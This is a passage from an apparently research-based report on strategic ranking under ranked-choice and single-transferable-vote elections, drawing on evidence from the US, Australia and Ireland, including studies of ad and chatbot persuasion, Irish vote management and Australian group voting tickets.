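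There is no earlier measurement for the 2025 primary. Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other, and 65 per cent of Mamdani's voters ranked Lander second, while 40 per cent of Lander's ranked Mamdani second, according to FairVote's *New York City cast vote record* (2025). Only the second choices of Lander's voters could affect the result, because Mamdani was never eliminated. The lower rankings of Liberal voters in Hawthorn and Poliquin's supporters in Maine would also never count. High compliance in such cases is a poor guide to what people would do when their lower rankings could elect somebody.

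Voters don't always support the ally their candidate endorses, even in a close contest. In a 2020 San Francisco race, David Lee and Connie Chan endorsed each other, but only 39 per cent of Lee's ballots went to Chan, and Hutchinson and Fitzgerald note that more of his supporters preferred her opponent. Chan still won by 125 votes, so even a small effect from the endorsement would have decided the race.

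The effect of advice to rank nobody else is even harder to separate from what voters would do anyway. Otis and Zawora, in *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength*, found that winners' supporters ranked fewer candidates on average than other voters in 78 per cent of 196 American elections. People whose favourite looks safe have less reason to rank a second choice. Poliquin led on first choices in 2018, so his supporters might have ranked few candidates even if he had welcomed the new system.

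### Asking supporters to put someone else first

No published study seems to have measured how many supporters would rank another candidate above their favourite because a campaign asked them to. Campaigns may not ask. Anthony and colleagues collected tweets from Alaska's candidates, parties and interest groups in 2022, and they quote no candidate asking supporters to do this. The Democratic Senate candidate, Patricia Chesbro, instead told voters that they could block Kelly Tshibaka and still "vote your conscience" by ranking Chesbro first. Like Left's campaign in Case A, hers had no reason to encourage a compromise.

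The nearest evidence comes from elections without ranked ballots. In recent British general elections, held under plurality voting, about a third of voters have had a reason to vote tactically, and between a third and a half of those, or 11 to 17 per cent of all voters, have done so, according to *Encouraging loyalty and defection* (2024). The study surveyed the same people repeatedly over three elections to separate the effect of party contact from changes in what voters wanted. As its title suggests, campaigns can encourage both loyalty and defection, since a voter's favourite party has as much reason to contact them as the tactical alternative does.

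The best-known centralised appeal is Alexei Navalny's Smart Voting project in Russia, which asked opposition supporters to vote for the candidate in each district with the best chance against the ruling party, whatever they thought of that candidate. Turchenko and Golosov (2021), in *Smart enough to make a difference*, concluded that it made a significant difference to St Petersburg's 2019 municipal elections. But it may have worked mainly by raising turnout. Turchenko, in *The impact of Smart Voting on the 2020 elections*, suggests that it mobilised opposition supporters who had not previously voted. If so, the extra votes did not come from people switching away from a favourite candidate.

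Vote lending in Germany resembles a pushover more closely. A party normally needs 5 per cent of the vote to win seats under the country's proportional system, so supporters of a large party sometimes lend votes to a small ally. In Lower Saxony's 2013 state election, many Christian Democrats did this for the Free Democrats, who had been at risk of missing the threshold. Nobody could control how many supporters lent their votes, and the Free Democrats finished with 9.9 per cent, almost twice what they needed. The two parties together lost by one seat.

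These voters had reasons that a ranked ballot removes, and it is easier to explain a wasted vote in a leaflet than a compromise under IRV. British or Russian response rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what such a campaign could achieve.

### What advertising and chatbots can add

A campaign that cannot rely on a candidate's personal request may try to persuade voters directly. For years, research suggested that this would be difficult. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. They found effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot rely on party labels. This exception matters here because many American ranked elections are primaries or non-partisan city contests.

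Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 randomised experiments. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote intention by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little with the message, the audience or the timing, which suggests that campaigns would gain little from tailoring advertisements to each voter.

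Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting with policy messages and found a larger benefit. Messages chosen to suit people's characteristics were at least 70 per cent more persuasive than alternatives such as showing everyone the best single message. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and using more than one characteristic added nothing. A 70 per cent improvement would raise an effect of 0.7 points to only 1.2 points. In a ranked race, a voter file is probably more useful for finding the few people whose rankings matter than for tailoring messages to them.

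Conversations with a chatbot have larger effects. In trials that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2025, people discussed an election with an AI model that argued for one of the leading candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters about 10 points.

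Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising the argument added less than a point. Including many factual claims worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Newer models may be more persuasive than those in either study.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is the harder problem. Participants in these trials had agreed to a conversation, but most voters would not start one with a campaign's chatbot. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) accounted for this and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning, but that conventional methods were easier to scale up. None of these trials had participants rank candidates.

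### How many votes this would move

Case A shows how the effects would matter in a close ranked race. With 100,000 voters, Left wins if 2,001 of Centre's 28,000 supporters rank Left above Right instead of below. A compromise also takes 2,001 of Left's 32,000 supporters. The table treats each measured effect as if the advice or advertisement had caused all of it.

| Request | Effect taken from | Size | Votes moved (2,001 needed) |
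|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's supporters: rank Left second | Greens' cards, New South Wales | 7 points | 1,960 |
| Centre's supporters: rank Left second | Yang's endorsement of Garcia | 11 points | 3,080 |
| Centre's supporters: rank Left second | Alaska, August to November 2022 | 17 points | 4,760 |
| Left's supporters: put Centre first | An advertisement that all of them see | 0.7 points | 224 |
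| Left's supporters: put Centre first | A chatbot that all of them talk to | 10 points | 3,200 |
| Left's supporters: put Centre first | A chatbot that one in 20 of them talk to | 10 points | 160 |

An endorsement could plausibly change this result, even if the effect were somewhat smaller than the American figures. Advice that only persuades people to fill in blank places has half the effect, because it adds a vote to Left without taking one from Right. For the compromise, a chatbot with a 10-point effect would need to talk to about 20,000 of Left's supporters, or five in eight. The last three rows also assume that persuading someone to abandon a favourite is as easy as improving their opinion of a rival, which is probably optimistic.

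A pushover would be harder to arrange by the same means. In Case B with 100,000 voters, showing an advertisement to all 40,000 of Right's supporters would move 280 votes, far fewer than the 2,001 needed. A chatbot that talked to all of them would move 4,000, which is one too many and would leave Right and Left tied.

Ordinary persuasion matters more when the electorate is large and the margin is thin. About 940,000 people voted in New York's 2021 mayoral primary, and Adams beat Garcia by 7,197 votes. Garcia would have overturned that lead if 3,599 people had ranked her above him instead of below. An effect of 0.7 points on the whole electorate would be about 6,600 votes. But Adams's campaign advertised too, and a campaign gains only the difference between its effect and its opponent's. Those votes would come from changes in voters' honest opinions, without any strategic ranking.

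### Limits on targeting

A European Union regulation that took full effect in October 2025 restricts the data behind such campaigns and requires advertisers to label political advertisements and say who paid for them. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data that those people provided and expressly agreed to have used for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive information such as political opinions or ethnic origin, which rules out the preference scores in an American voter file.

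Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying that the rules were too difficult to apply. Ireland, which elects its president by IRV, held a presidential election two weeks after the regulation took full effect. Campaigns there could still canvass, print leaflets and post on their own accounts, but they could no longer pay the two largest online platforms to show selected voters a ranking message.

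American campaigns face no comparable federal law, so the companies that sell online advertising set most of the limits. Google announced in 2019 that election advertisers could choose their audiences only by age, sex, postcode and the content people were viewing. In 2022, Meta removed options for targeting people by their apparent political beliefs but continued to let campaigns upload lists of names to match with its users. A campaign can therefore take several thousand people from its voter file and show an advertisement mainly to them.

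Both companies also keep public archives of the political advertisements they run in the United States. A rival could search them, find an appeal to lend votes and publicise it before election day. Text messages, letters and doorstep conversations are not publicly archived, so a campaign that wanted to keep a pushover strategy secret would have more reason to use them.

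## How many voters rank strategically, from surveys and ballot records

Some voters rank strategically without any campaign asking them to, and a campaign hoping to persuade more would want to know how many already do. Election officials cannot tell from the ballots, because a Left supporter in Case A who marks Centre first casts a ballot that looks like one from a voter who likes Centre best. Researchers have to learn voters' real preferences some other way, and each of their methods can mistake a sincere ballot for a strategic one.

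### Three ways of finding out

One method is to ask people how much they like each party or candidate and check whether they voted for the one they rated highest. Blais and Gschwend (2010) point out that the comparison should be with the voter's preference at that election, not the party they usually support. A lifelong Labor voter who likes an independent better this year and ranks the independent first is voting sincerely.

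A mismatch does not establish the motive either. Blais and Gschwend used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a set of post-election surveys from many countries. The surveys did not record what result voters expected in their district, so the researchers had to infer how much of the mismatch was strategic.

Small errors in the ratings can also cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose 3 per cent of voters rank strategically, and 5 per cent of the rest name the wrong favourite in the interview, perhaps because they like two candidates about equally. The survey would show a mismatch for nearly 8 per cent of voters, and more than half of those voters would be sincere.

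Researchers can instead ask voters for their reasons, but the answers depend on the options offered. For *Explaining the 2022 Australian Federal Election Result*, Biddle and McAllister (2022) surveyed 3,556 people just after the vote. Most had also answered a survey in April, and 675 had changed their minds since then. The researchers asked them what had influenced their final decision and coded eight reasons. About 32 per cent said their view of the local candidates had changed, and 8.5 per cent mentioned pressure or advice from family or friends.

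None of the eight reasons was that the voter's favourite could not win, so anyone with a tactical motive would have had to answer "other". A quarter chose "other", compared with about 6 per cent after the 2019 election, but that answer could also cover many non-tactical reasons.

The third method is to infer strategy from a change in how people vote, either between two elections or between two ballots on the same day. People also change their votes because they change their minds, or because a candidate they like is standing for the first time. The method misses anyone who ranks strategically at every election, since their vote stays the same.

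Pre-election polls do not solve the problem, because a poll that asks how people will rank the candidates records the false ranking a strategic voter plans to submit.

### When it pays to put an independent first

The largest body of evidence on strategic first choices under IRV concerns Australia's "teal" independents, named for their mix of green and blue (Liberal) policies. In 2022, six of them defeated Liberal MPs in seats the party had considered safe. A teal in such a seat is in a similar position to Centre in Case A, with Labor as Left and the Liberal as Right.

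The Tally Room (2022), an Australian election website, compared the Liberals' 2019 results in four seats against an independent and against Labor. Officials had counted the final round against the independent, or in Mayo a minor-party candidate who resembled one, and had also worked out the result against Labor.

| Seat | Liberal share against the independent | Liberal share against Labor |
|---|---|---|
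| Indi | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Mayo | 44.9% | 52.5% |
| Warringah | 42.8% | 52.1% |
| Wentworth | 51.3% | 59.9% |

In the first three seats, the Liberal lost but would have beaten Labor. A Labor supporter there had a reason to compromise only if Labor might otherwise push the independent into third place. This was not a risk in 2019, because the independent was far ahead of Labor on first choices in all four seats.

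Supporters of the independents sometimes made the case more broadly. In February 2022 the group Voices of Goldstein warned on Twitter that voting Labor in a seat with one of these independents "may hand the seat to the Liberal party". Some replies called this disinformation, since a Labor ballot normally passes to the voter's next choice. According to The Tally Room, the tweet was too sweeping but possibly true in a few seats, including Goldstein.

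The site also explained why the same reasoning rarely applies between Labor and the Greens. Each party's voters strongly prefer the other party to the Liberals, so if one of the two can win the final round, the other usually can too, and their supporters can safely rank the parties in their true order of preference.

### What teal voters had done before

Cameron, McAllister and colleagues (2022), in *The 2022 Australian Federal Election*, reported that 31 per cent of teal voters in Biddle and McAllister's survey recalled voting Labor in 2019, 24 per cent Greens and 18 per cent Coalition. They concluded that a majority of teal voters were "tactical voters intent on unseating the incumbent Liberal", and that tactical voting was far higher than most international studies find.

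That conclusion treats a past vote as a present preference. Most of these candidates were standing for the first time, so voters who preferred them to Labor could not have shown it in 2019. On a left–right scale from 0 to 10, teal voters placed themselves at 4.4 and Labor voters at 4.3, which is consistent with Labor supporters voting tactically but also with people voting for an independent they agreed with. Teal voters placed the Liberals further right than Labor voters did, at 7.1 against 6.6, so they may have been keener to remove the Liberals.

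The sample also had few teal voters, as Cameron and colleagues acknowledge. If there were 100, the combined Labor and Greens figure of 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The Greens' share of that figure is probably too high, because 19.8 per cent of the survey's voters said they voted Greens in 2022, compared with 12.2 per cent in the count.

Three years later, Cameron, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Australian Federal Election*, looked at everyone who had voted for an independent. Of these, 38 per cent had voted Labor in 2022, 12 per cent Greens and 8 per cent the Coalition, while another 38 per cent had already backed an independent or minor party. The combined Labor and Greens share was 50 per cent, only five points lower than before, but the researchers suggested that "perhaps up to a third" of independent voters were voting tactically. The estimate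 fell from a majority to a third mostly because the researchers counted fewer of the switchers as tactical.

Some of the 38 per cent who had not switched could also have voted tactically, and Cameron and colleagues think tactical voting is becoming a habit for some people. Independent voters clearly preferred Labor to the Liberals. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated Labor 5.9, the Greens 5.3 and the Liberals 2.3. But the question covered only the parties, so we cannot tell whether these voters liked Labor better than the independent they ranked first.

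### The gap between two ballots on the same day

Australians elect the House of Representatives by IRV and the Senate by STV, usually on the same day. The community independents did not run for the Senate outside the Australian Capital Territory in 2025, so their supporters in the rest of the country had to choose someone else in the Senate vote.

The Tally Room's *The House-Senate vote difference* found 14 seats in 2025 where Labor's House vote share was at least 10 points below its Senate share. Independents won 11 of them and ran strongly in the other three. Labor's own review of the election put the average gap in 14 such seats at just over 16 points, ranging from almost 11 to 22.4, according to Pearls and Irritations' *What Labor’s review reveals about tactical voting and the Teals*. That opinion piece estimates tactical voting in the high teens, on the basis that Labor normally does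 2.5 to 5 points better in the House than in the Senate.

The usual advantage seems too large to use as a correction for 2025. Nationally, Labor's House vote was half a point below its Senate vote. If it was 16 points below in each of the 14 seats, and all 150 seats had the same number of voters, it was only about one point above in the other 136. That leaves a gap of about 17 points to explain.

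Not all 17 points were tactical. The Tally Room estimates that the Coalition's House vote in seats with prominent independents was also about 5 points lower than its Senate vote would suggest. Coalition supporters have no reason to vote tactically against a Liberal, so most of those who switched presumably liked the independent. Some Labor supporters will have switched for the same reason, and probably more of them did, because independent voters' views are closer to Labor's.

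Whatever the motive, this many votes can decide who reaches the final round. In a hypothetical seat, the Liberal has 38 per cent of first choices, the independent 33, Labor 14 and others 15. If 17 points of the independent's vote went back to Labor, Labor would have 31 and the independent 16. The independent would probably be eliminated, and in a seat like Indi or Warringah the Liberal would then win. No single Labor supporter needed to compromise, because the independent was already 19 points ahead of Labor, but that lead existed only because so many other Labor supporters had ranked the independent first.

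### American surveys and ballots

American research offers no comparable estimate. Simmons and Waterbury ran a survey experiment during a US Senate election to compare how people choose under ranked and plurality voting. They found that ranked ballots may reduce both sincere and strategic voting. More people seemed unsure how to decide, and their choices looked neither sincere nor strategic. As in the Canadian laboratory, counting every departure from a sincere ranking as strategy would therefore overstate how many people voted strategically.

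Lack of knowledge can produce similar ballots. During San Francisco's 2020 election, researchers asked 1,286 residents to rank the real candidates for the Board of Supervisors. In one part of the experiment, they showed a randomly chosen group a voter guide listing the candidates' positions on six local issues beside the respondent's own answers.

New America's *Ranked-Choice Voting and Political Expression* reports that respondents without the guide agreed with their first choice on 55.5 per cent of the issues, with no clear difference in agreement between their first, second and third choices. With the guide, agreement with the first choice rose to 59.7 per cent overall, and from 53.9 to 60.7 per cent among people who knew little about local politics. Someone comparing the unguided rankings with policy views could easily have mistaken confusion for strategy. The guide gave no information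 about who was likely to win, so the experiment did not test whether people would rank strategically if they had that information.

Most other surveys of American ranked elections have asked whether voters understand the ballot. In an exit poll of New York's 2021 primaries, 96.5 per cent said they understood ranked voting at least somewhat well, according to New America's *The Voting Experience*, and 88.5 per cent said they had ranked at least two candidates for mayor. Sincere and strategic voters could both give these answers, so the figures don't measure how many ranked strategically.

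The ballot records from New York and Alaska have the same limitation as any other ballots, but Alaska's two US House elections in 2022 allow a rough version of the third method. Palin's supporters had seen in the August count that she lost to Peltola and that Begich was close behind her. If many of them had compromised in November, Begich should have gained on Palin. With three candidates left, Palin's share fell from about 31 per cent in August to 26 in November, and Begich's from about 28.5 to 24.5. The gap between them narrowed by only about a point, and a shift of half a per cent of voters from Palin to Begich could explain that. Turnout was much higher in November and some voters moved to Peltola, so movements the other way could hide a larger number of compromises. Still, there is no sign of a large shift, even though voters had the best information they could get.

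### Comparison with plurality elections

The share of voters who vote strategically depends partly on how many have a reason to. *Comparing Strategic Voting Under FPTP and PR* (Abramson, Aldrich, Blais and colleagues, 2010) found similar patterns of strategic voting under plurality and proportional systems. In every election, small parties tended to lose votes to large ones. The rate was higher under proportional systems because they have more small parties, and so more voters whose favourite is small. A low rate under IRV could mean that few voters have something to gain, or that those who do rarely act on it.

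The table separates the two. The British and Canadian figures are the plurality-election figures given earlier. The Australian row uses the 17-point gap, averaged over 150 seats to get the national figure. In many of the 14 seats, Labor won more than 30 per cent of the Senate vote but only 10 to 20 per cent of the House vote, so about half of its Senate voters chose someone else in the House.

| Elections | Strategic share of all voters | Strategic share of those with a reason |
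|---|---|---|
| Britain, recent general elections (plurality) | 11–17% | Between a third and a half |
| Canada, 1988 (plurality) | 6% | 28% |
| Australia, 2025, Labor supporters in 14 seats (IRV) | At most 1.6% nationally, or 17% in those seats | At most about half |

As a share of all voters, the Australian figure is much smaller than the British one. Among voters with a reason to vote strategically, the upper limit is about the same as in Britain. This comparison is rough because some Labor supporters in these seats had no need to compromise, and the table counts only Labor's supporters. Still, it suggests that IRV reduces strategic voting mostly by giving fewer voters a reason to do it, not by making voters who have a reason less willing.

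The survey of teal voters gives a slightly higher national limit. Independents of all kinds won about 5 per cent of first choices in 2022. If 55 per cent of those votes were tactical, just under 3 per cent of the electorate voted tactically for an independent.

### How much of this campaigns could account for

The Australian evidence suggests that between almost none and 3 per cent of voters nationally rank an independent first for strategic reasons. In the seats where this is most common, the share is at most about 17 per cent. Campaigns could have prompted only some of these votes, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

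Hendriks and Reid, in *An electoral test for the Community Independents*, count 38 community independents in 2025. Of these, 33 received money and other support from Climate 200, a crowdfunding organisation, and all 33 stood for the House. Only 14 seats had a gap of 10 points or more, so at least 19 of the 33 did not attract Labor supporters on that scale. Support from Climate 200 was therefore not enough by itself to draw that many Labor supporters, and voters may have been judging for themselves whether an independent could win.

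The effects of ranking advice in other elections give a rough upper limit on what a campaign could gain. Requests to rank an ally second changed the rankings of 7 to 17 per cent of a candidate's supporters, if the advice caused the whole change. If an independent's campaign persuaded the same share of Labor supporters in a seat where they are 31 per cent of voters, it would gain 2 to 5 points, or between an eighth and a third of the 17-point gap. This estimate is generous, because the independent is asking another party's supporters to move their favourite down.

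The 2018 Wentworth by-election shows how hard it is to check such a figure. Polls beforehand suggested that the independent Kerryn Phelps and Labor's Tim Murray were level in second place, and people argued publicly that only Phelps could beat the Liberal. She did better against Murray than the polls had suggested, but The Tally Room could not say whether Labor supporters had ranked her first to beat the Liberal or the polls had been wrong.

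Every numerical estimate for IRV in this range comes from Australia, where voting is compulsory. The Tally Room notes that seats an independent can win but Labor cannot are more common when voters must number every candidate, because fewer ballots run out of preferences. Australians must do this in House elections but Americans don't have to, so fewer Americans are likely to face the choice that Labor's supporters had in these seats.

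## Coordinated ranking organised by parties in Ireland and Australia

Irish parties ask their own supporters in whole towns to put a different candidate first, whereas Australia's independents have to win over other parties' supporters one voter at a time. Until 2016 in the Senate, and until 2026 in the state of Victoria, Australian parties could also decide which candidate a supporter's ballot went to next without asking the supporter. Both party practices arose under STV, where one party can win several seats in the same constituency.

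### Why an even split can win an extra seat

Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked-Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, describes vote management as limiting how many candidates a party nominates and spreading its supporters' first choices evenly among them.

Suppose 100 voters fill three seats, so the quota is 26. One party has two candidates, North and South, who live at opposite ends of the constituency and together have 47 first choices, or 1.8 quotas. Two other parties have one candidate each, East with 33 first choices and West with 20. East's supporters rank nobody else. Two-thirds of North's supporters rank South second, two-thirds of South's rank North second, and the rest rank only their first choice.

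| First choices (North, South) | North's surplus | South's votes after the surplus | Seats for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 23 | None | 23 | 2 |
| 28, 19 | 2 | 20.3 | 2 |
| 32, 15 | 6 | 19 | 1 |
| 38, 9 | 12 | 17 | 1 |

In the first row, East wins a seat at once, West drops out with 20 votes, and North and South take the other two seats although neither has reached the quota. In the last row, North wins at once with 12 votes above the quota. Only 8 of those transfer to South, who finishes on 17, and West takes the third seat.

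The party loses votes only when a candidate has a surplus, because a third of the surplus then leaves the party. If all of North's supporters had ranked South second, South would have finished with 21 votes in each of the last three rows and beaten West every time. Even perfect loyalty is not always enough. If West had 22 votes and East 31, South's 21 would lose, while the 24–23 split would still win both seats.

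North starts with 38 supporters and South with 9, and the party needs between 10 and 19 of North's supporters to put South first. If nine do, South only ties with West, and if 20 do, North only ties with West. This range is much easier to hit than the target for the pushover in Case B, where exactly three of Right's 40 supporters had to move. Supporters who switch are still ranking falsely, but their ballots help a colleague of their favourite, and the worst likely result is that the party wins one seat instead of two. North takes the larger risk, because a successful appeal can leave North behind South.

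### How Irish parties divide a constituency

Irish general elections fill three, four or five seats in each constituency, and the larger parties usually nominate two or more candidates in their stronger areas. They choose candidates from different towns because many Irish voters favour someone local. Santucci treats a slate of neighbourhood candidates as the normal strategy under STV.

The party then pays for polls in the constituencies it expects to be close, to see how far apart its candidates are. It assigns each candidate a separate part of the constituency to canvass. If one candidate is still too far ahead in the last days of the campaign, the party sends letters to that candidate's strongest districts asking supporters to rank the running mate first and the leading candidate second. The leading candidate often signs these letters.

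Parties also learn from the counts. Volunteers called tallymen stand at the barrier as officials open each ballot box and note the first choices they see. Rival parties usually share the work and the results, so they all know how each village voted, which the official figures do not show.

The national results suggest that the distribution of a party's vote affects how many seats it wins. In 1992, Fianna Fáil won 39.1 per cent of first choices and 68 of the 166 seats in the Dáil, the lower house. In 1997, it won 39.3 per cent and 77 seats. Observers gave much of the credit to vote management. But Fianna Fáil was also allied with a smaller party, the Progressive Democrats, in 1997, and transfers from that party's supporters explain some of the gain.

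Results in single constituencies show the mechanism more clearly. Each of these elected five members, except Dublin Central, which elected four.

| Constituency | Party | Candidates | First choices, in quotas | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin Central, 2007 | Fianna Fáil | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Mayo, 2011 | Fine Gael | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Carlow–Kilkenny, 2011 | Fine Gael | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Carlow–Kilkenny, 2011 | Fianna Fáil | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
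| Dublin Bay North, 2020 | Sinn Féin | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

Carlow–Kilkenny is the closest to the worked example. Fine Gael's three candidates had about 14.8, 14.3 and 10.1 per cent of first choices, against a quota of 16.7 per cent. None had a surplus that could transfer to other parties, and all three stayed in the count and won. Fianna Fáil's candidates had about 12.9, 9.2 and 6.0 per cent, and only the first won a seat. Fine Gael was also far more popular than Fianna Fáil with other parties' voters that year, so its balanced ticket was probably not the only reason it won a third seat.

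In Mayo, the party's first-choice votes were also evenly spread, at least between its bottom two candidates. Michelle Mulherin had 8,851 and John O'Mahony 8,667, while Enda Kenny, the party leader, had 17,472 and Michael Ring 13,180. The four came from different parts of the county, and many of their supporters would have voted for the local candidate without any instruction.

An uneven split matters little when a party has more votes than it needs, as Fianna Fáil did in Dublin Central. Bertie Ahern, then prime minister, had 12,734 first choices, about 1.8 quotas. His running mate Cyprian Brady had 939 and still won a seat, mostly on Ahern's surplus. The third Fianna Fáil candidate, Mary Fitzpatrick, had 1,725 but was eliminated before Brady. Just before polling day, Ahern's local organisation had delivered letters asking his supporters to give Brady their second choices, and Fitzpatrick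 complained. The party had enough votes for two seats either way, so the letters could not have won it an extra one, but they may have decided whether Brady or Fitzpatrick got the second.

Sinn Féin nominated too few candidates in Ireland's 2020 general election. It won 24.5 per cent of first choices, more than any other party, but had only 42 candidates, of whom 37 won. In Dublin Bay North, Denise Mitchell had 21,344 votes and no running mate, so her whole surplus went to other parties or to nobody. Sinn Féin had done badly in local elections the year before and chose its candidates before its support jumped in the last weeks of the campaign. Constituency polls taken when the party was choosing candidates could not have shown this later support.

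In the general election of November 2024, Sinn Féin nominated 71 candidates and won 39 seats with 19.0 per cent of the vote. Fianna Fáil won 48 seats with 21.9 per cent, and Fine Gael won 38 with 20.8 per cent. Many of Fine Gael's sitting members had retired, and the party lost their personal votes, so the ten-seat gap is not clear evidence of good vote management by Fianna Fáil. In Wicklow, Fine Gael's leader, Simon Harris, won about one and a half quotas on first choices. His running mate, Edward Timmins, also won a seat, so a lopsided split again did no harm.

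### How many Irish voters comply

Nobody seems to have published a direct measure of how many people follow a letter asking them to reverse the order. Comparing tallies from boxes in districts that received the letter with those from similar boxes elsewhere could provide one, but it would be hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the candidates' local followings.

Party loyalty is easier to measure. Michael Gallagher, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, has tracked how often votes transferred from one Fianna Fáil candidate go to another who is still in the count. Roughly four in five did before 1990, and about two in three from the late 1990s. The worked example uses the later rate, which makes an even split of the party's vote among its candidates more valuable than it was when more transfers stayed within the party.

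The only full ballots from an Irish general election come from 2002, when Ireland tried electronic voting in a few constituencies. In Dublin North, almost 44,000 people ranked up to 12 candidates. The most common ranking, one party's three candidates in a particular order, appeared on only about 800 ballots, fewer than 2 per cent, and more than 16,000 rankings appeared once each. These figures understate how many voters followed their party's order, since a ballot that followed it and then ranked a few outsiders would count as a different ranking. Still, few voters seem to follow a party's list strictly.

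In the worked example, if the candidates start from 38 and 9, at least 26 per cent of North's supporters would have to switch, which is more than any effect of ranking advice that researchers have estimated in American elections. If they start from 32 and 15, only four of North's 32, or one in eight, would have to switch. This suggests that a party that has kept its candidates roughly level by dividing the constituency between them early needs only a modest response to its letters.

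### Preference deals and group voting tickets

Australian parties use a different arrangement, the preference deal, in which two parties agree to recommend each other's candidates above a common rival. In the House of Representatives, the deal covers how-to-vote cards, so it affects only the votes of people who copy the card. For three decades, Senate deals had a much larger effect.

Reid (2023), in *Group voting tickets and Victoria*, traces the use of party-lodged rankings in Australian Senate elections to 1983. Until then, voters had to number every candidate, and about 10 per cent of ballots on average were invalid. The new ballot let voters either number all the candidates below a line or write a single 1 above it for a party. Officials counted a single 1 as if the voter had written out the party's group voting ticket, a complete ranking of all the candidates that the party had lodged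 with the electoral authorities. Invalid ballots fell to about 3 per cent, and by the early 2000s more than 95 per cent of voters were choosing the single 1.

Voters could in principle look up the tickets before voting, and anyone who disliked a party's ticket could vote below the line. In New South Wales in 2013, that meant numbering 110 candidates.

A large party could use its ticket to help one rival over another. In Victoria in 2004, Labor's ticket placed Family First, a conservative Christian party, above the Greens. Family First's Steve Fielding won a Senate seat with about 1.9 per cent of first choices, and many Labor voters helped elect him without knowing it.

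Small parties could use tickets to pool their votes. In an ordinary Senate election each state fills six seats, and the quota is 14.3 per cent. Suppose ten small parties get 1.5 per cent each, and each party's ticket ranks the other nine above all the larger parties. As small parties are eliminated, their ballots pass to those that remain. If 95 per cent of the other nine parties' voters use the ticket, the last party left reaches 14.3 per cent and wins a seat. With how-to-vote cards instead, it would reach 5.6 per cent if 30 per cent of those voters copied the cards, and 2.2 per cent if 5 per cent did, which is about the share of small parties' voters who copy their cards.

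None of the ten can be sure of being the survivor, so all of them have a reason to join. The endorsement pacts that Deshpande and colleagues studied appeal to candidates for the same reason, but an Australian party could also deliver what it promised.

### Glenn Druery and the winners with tiny votes

Glenn Druery, whom newspapers call the "preference whisperer", made a career of arranging such deals. According to Reid, Druery founded the Outdoor Recreation Party and several others between 1996 and 1999, at first to win seats in the New South Wales upper house. He later organised an alliance of minor parties and set up a consultancy that brokered agreements elsewhere. The table lists some of the candidates who won under group voting tickets, though Druery did not arrange all of these results.

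| Election | Winner's party | First choices | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales upper house, 1999 | Outdoor Recreation | 7,264 votes (0.20%) | 4.5% |
| Senate, Victoria, 2013 | Motoring Enthusiast | 0.504% | 14.3% |
| Senate, Western Australia, 2013 | Australian Sports | 0.217% | 14.3% |
| Victorian upper house, 2018 | Transport Matters | 2,508 votes | 16.7% |
| Western Australian upper house, 2021 | Daylight Saving | 98 votes | 14.3% |
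| Victorian upper house, 2022 | Animal Justice | 1.53% | 16.7% |

The Transport Matters figure comes from a debate in the Parliament of Victoria (2026), and the Animal Justice figure comes from *Upper house shake-up looms as old voting system binned*, a report by AAP, Australia's national news agency.

The Western Australian Senate count still depended heavily on luck. Every ticket was public, so anyone who knew the elimination order could work out where nearly every ballot would go. On the first count, two small parties were 14 votes apart at one elimination, and Wayne Dropulich of the Sports Party lost. A recount reversed the two parties' order, with a 12-vote gap, which gave Dropulich a seat and changed the winner of another. Officials had lost 1,370 ballots between the two counts, so a court ordered a new election in 2014, which Dropulich lost.

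A secret recording made before Victoria's 2022 election captured Druery explaining his method and, AAP reports, a fee of $55,000. A rival adviser could not easily undercut him, because the value of the service depended on how many parties he could bring into the same agreement. In one Victorian region that year, Crikey counted at least ten small parties, plus the Liberals, whose tickets ranked Adem Somyurek, a former Labor minister, above the Reason Party incumbent, Fiona Patten. Somyurek won a seat and Patten lost hers.

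Deals of this kind depend on trust, because a party can break its promises when it lodges its tickets. In 2022 the Animal Justice Party took part in Druery's negotiations and secured favourable places on other parties' tickets, then lodged tickets that did not favour those parties in return. The party itself announced the deception. Its candidate Georgie Purcell won a seat in Northern Victoria.

Reid sets out a serious case for tickets, arguing that voters may legitimately leave their lower choices to a party they trust, and that small parties bring views into an upper house that would otherwise go unheard. The objection is that many voters did not know what they had agreed to. In *Victoria's Upper House electoral system* (2025), the state parliament's Electoral Matters Committee found that tickets had led officials to count votes "in ways that people do not know or understand".

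### The reforms of 2016 and 2026

Five minor-party candidates won Senate seats in the 2013 election, and the federal parliament abolished group voting tickets before the next one. Since 2016, Senate voters have been instructed on the ballot paper to number at least six parties above the line or 12 candidates below it. Reid reports that critics' fear of many ballots running out of choices largely did not come true.

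The reform also helps show what effect the tickets had. Parties still made deals and printed recommendations, but voters now had to write the numbers themselves. When accepting a party's complete ranking took a single mark, more than 95 per cent of voters did so. In 2025, fewer than a third of any large party's voters in the mainland states copied its card.

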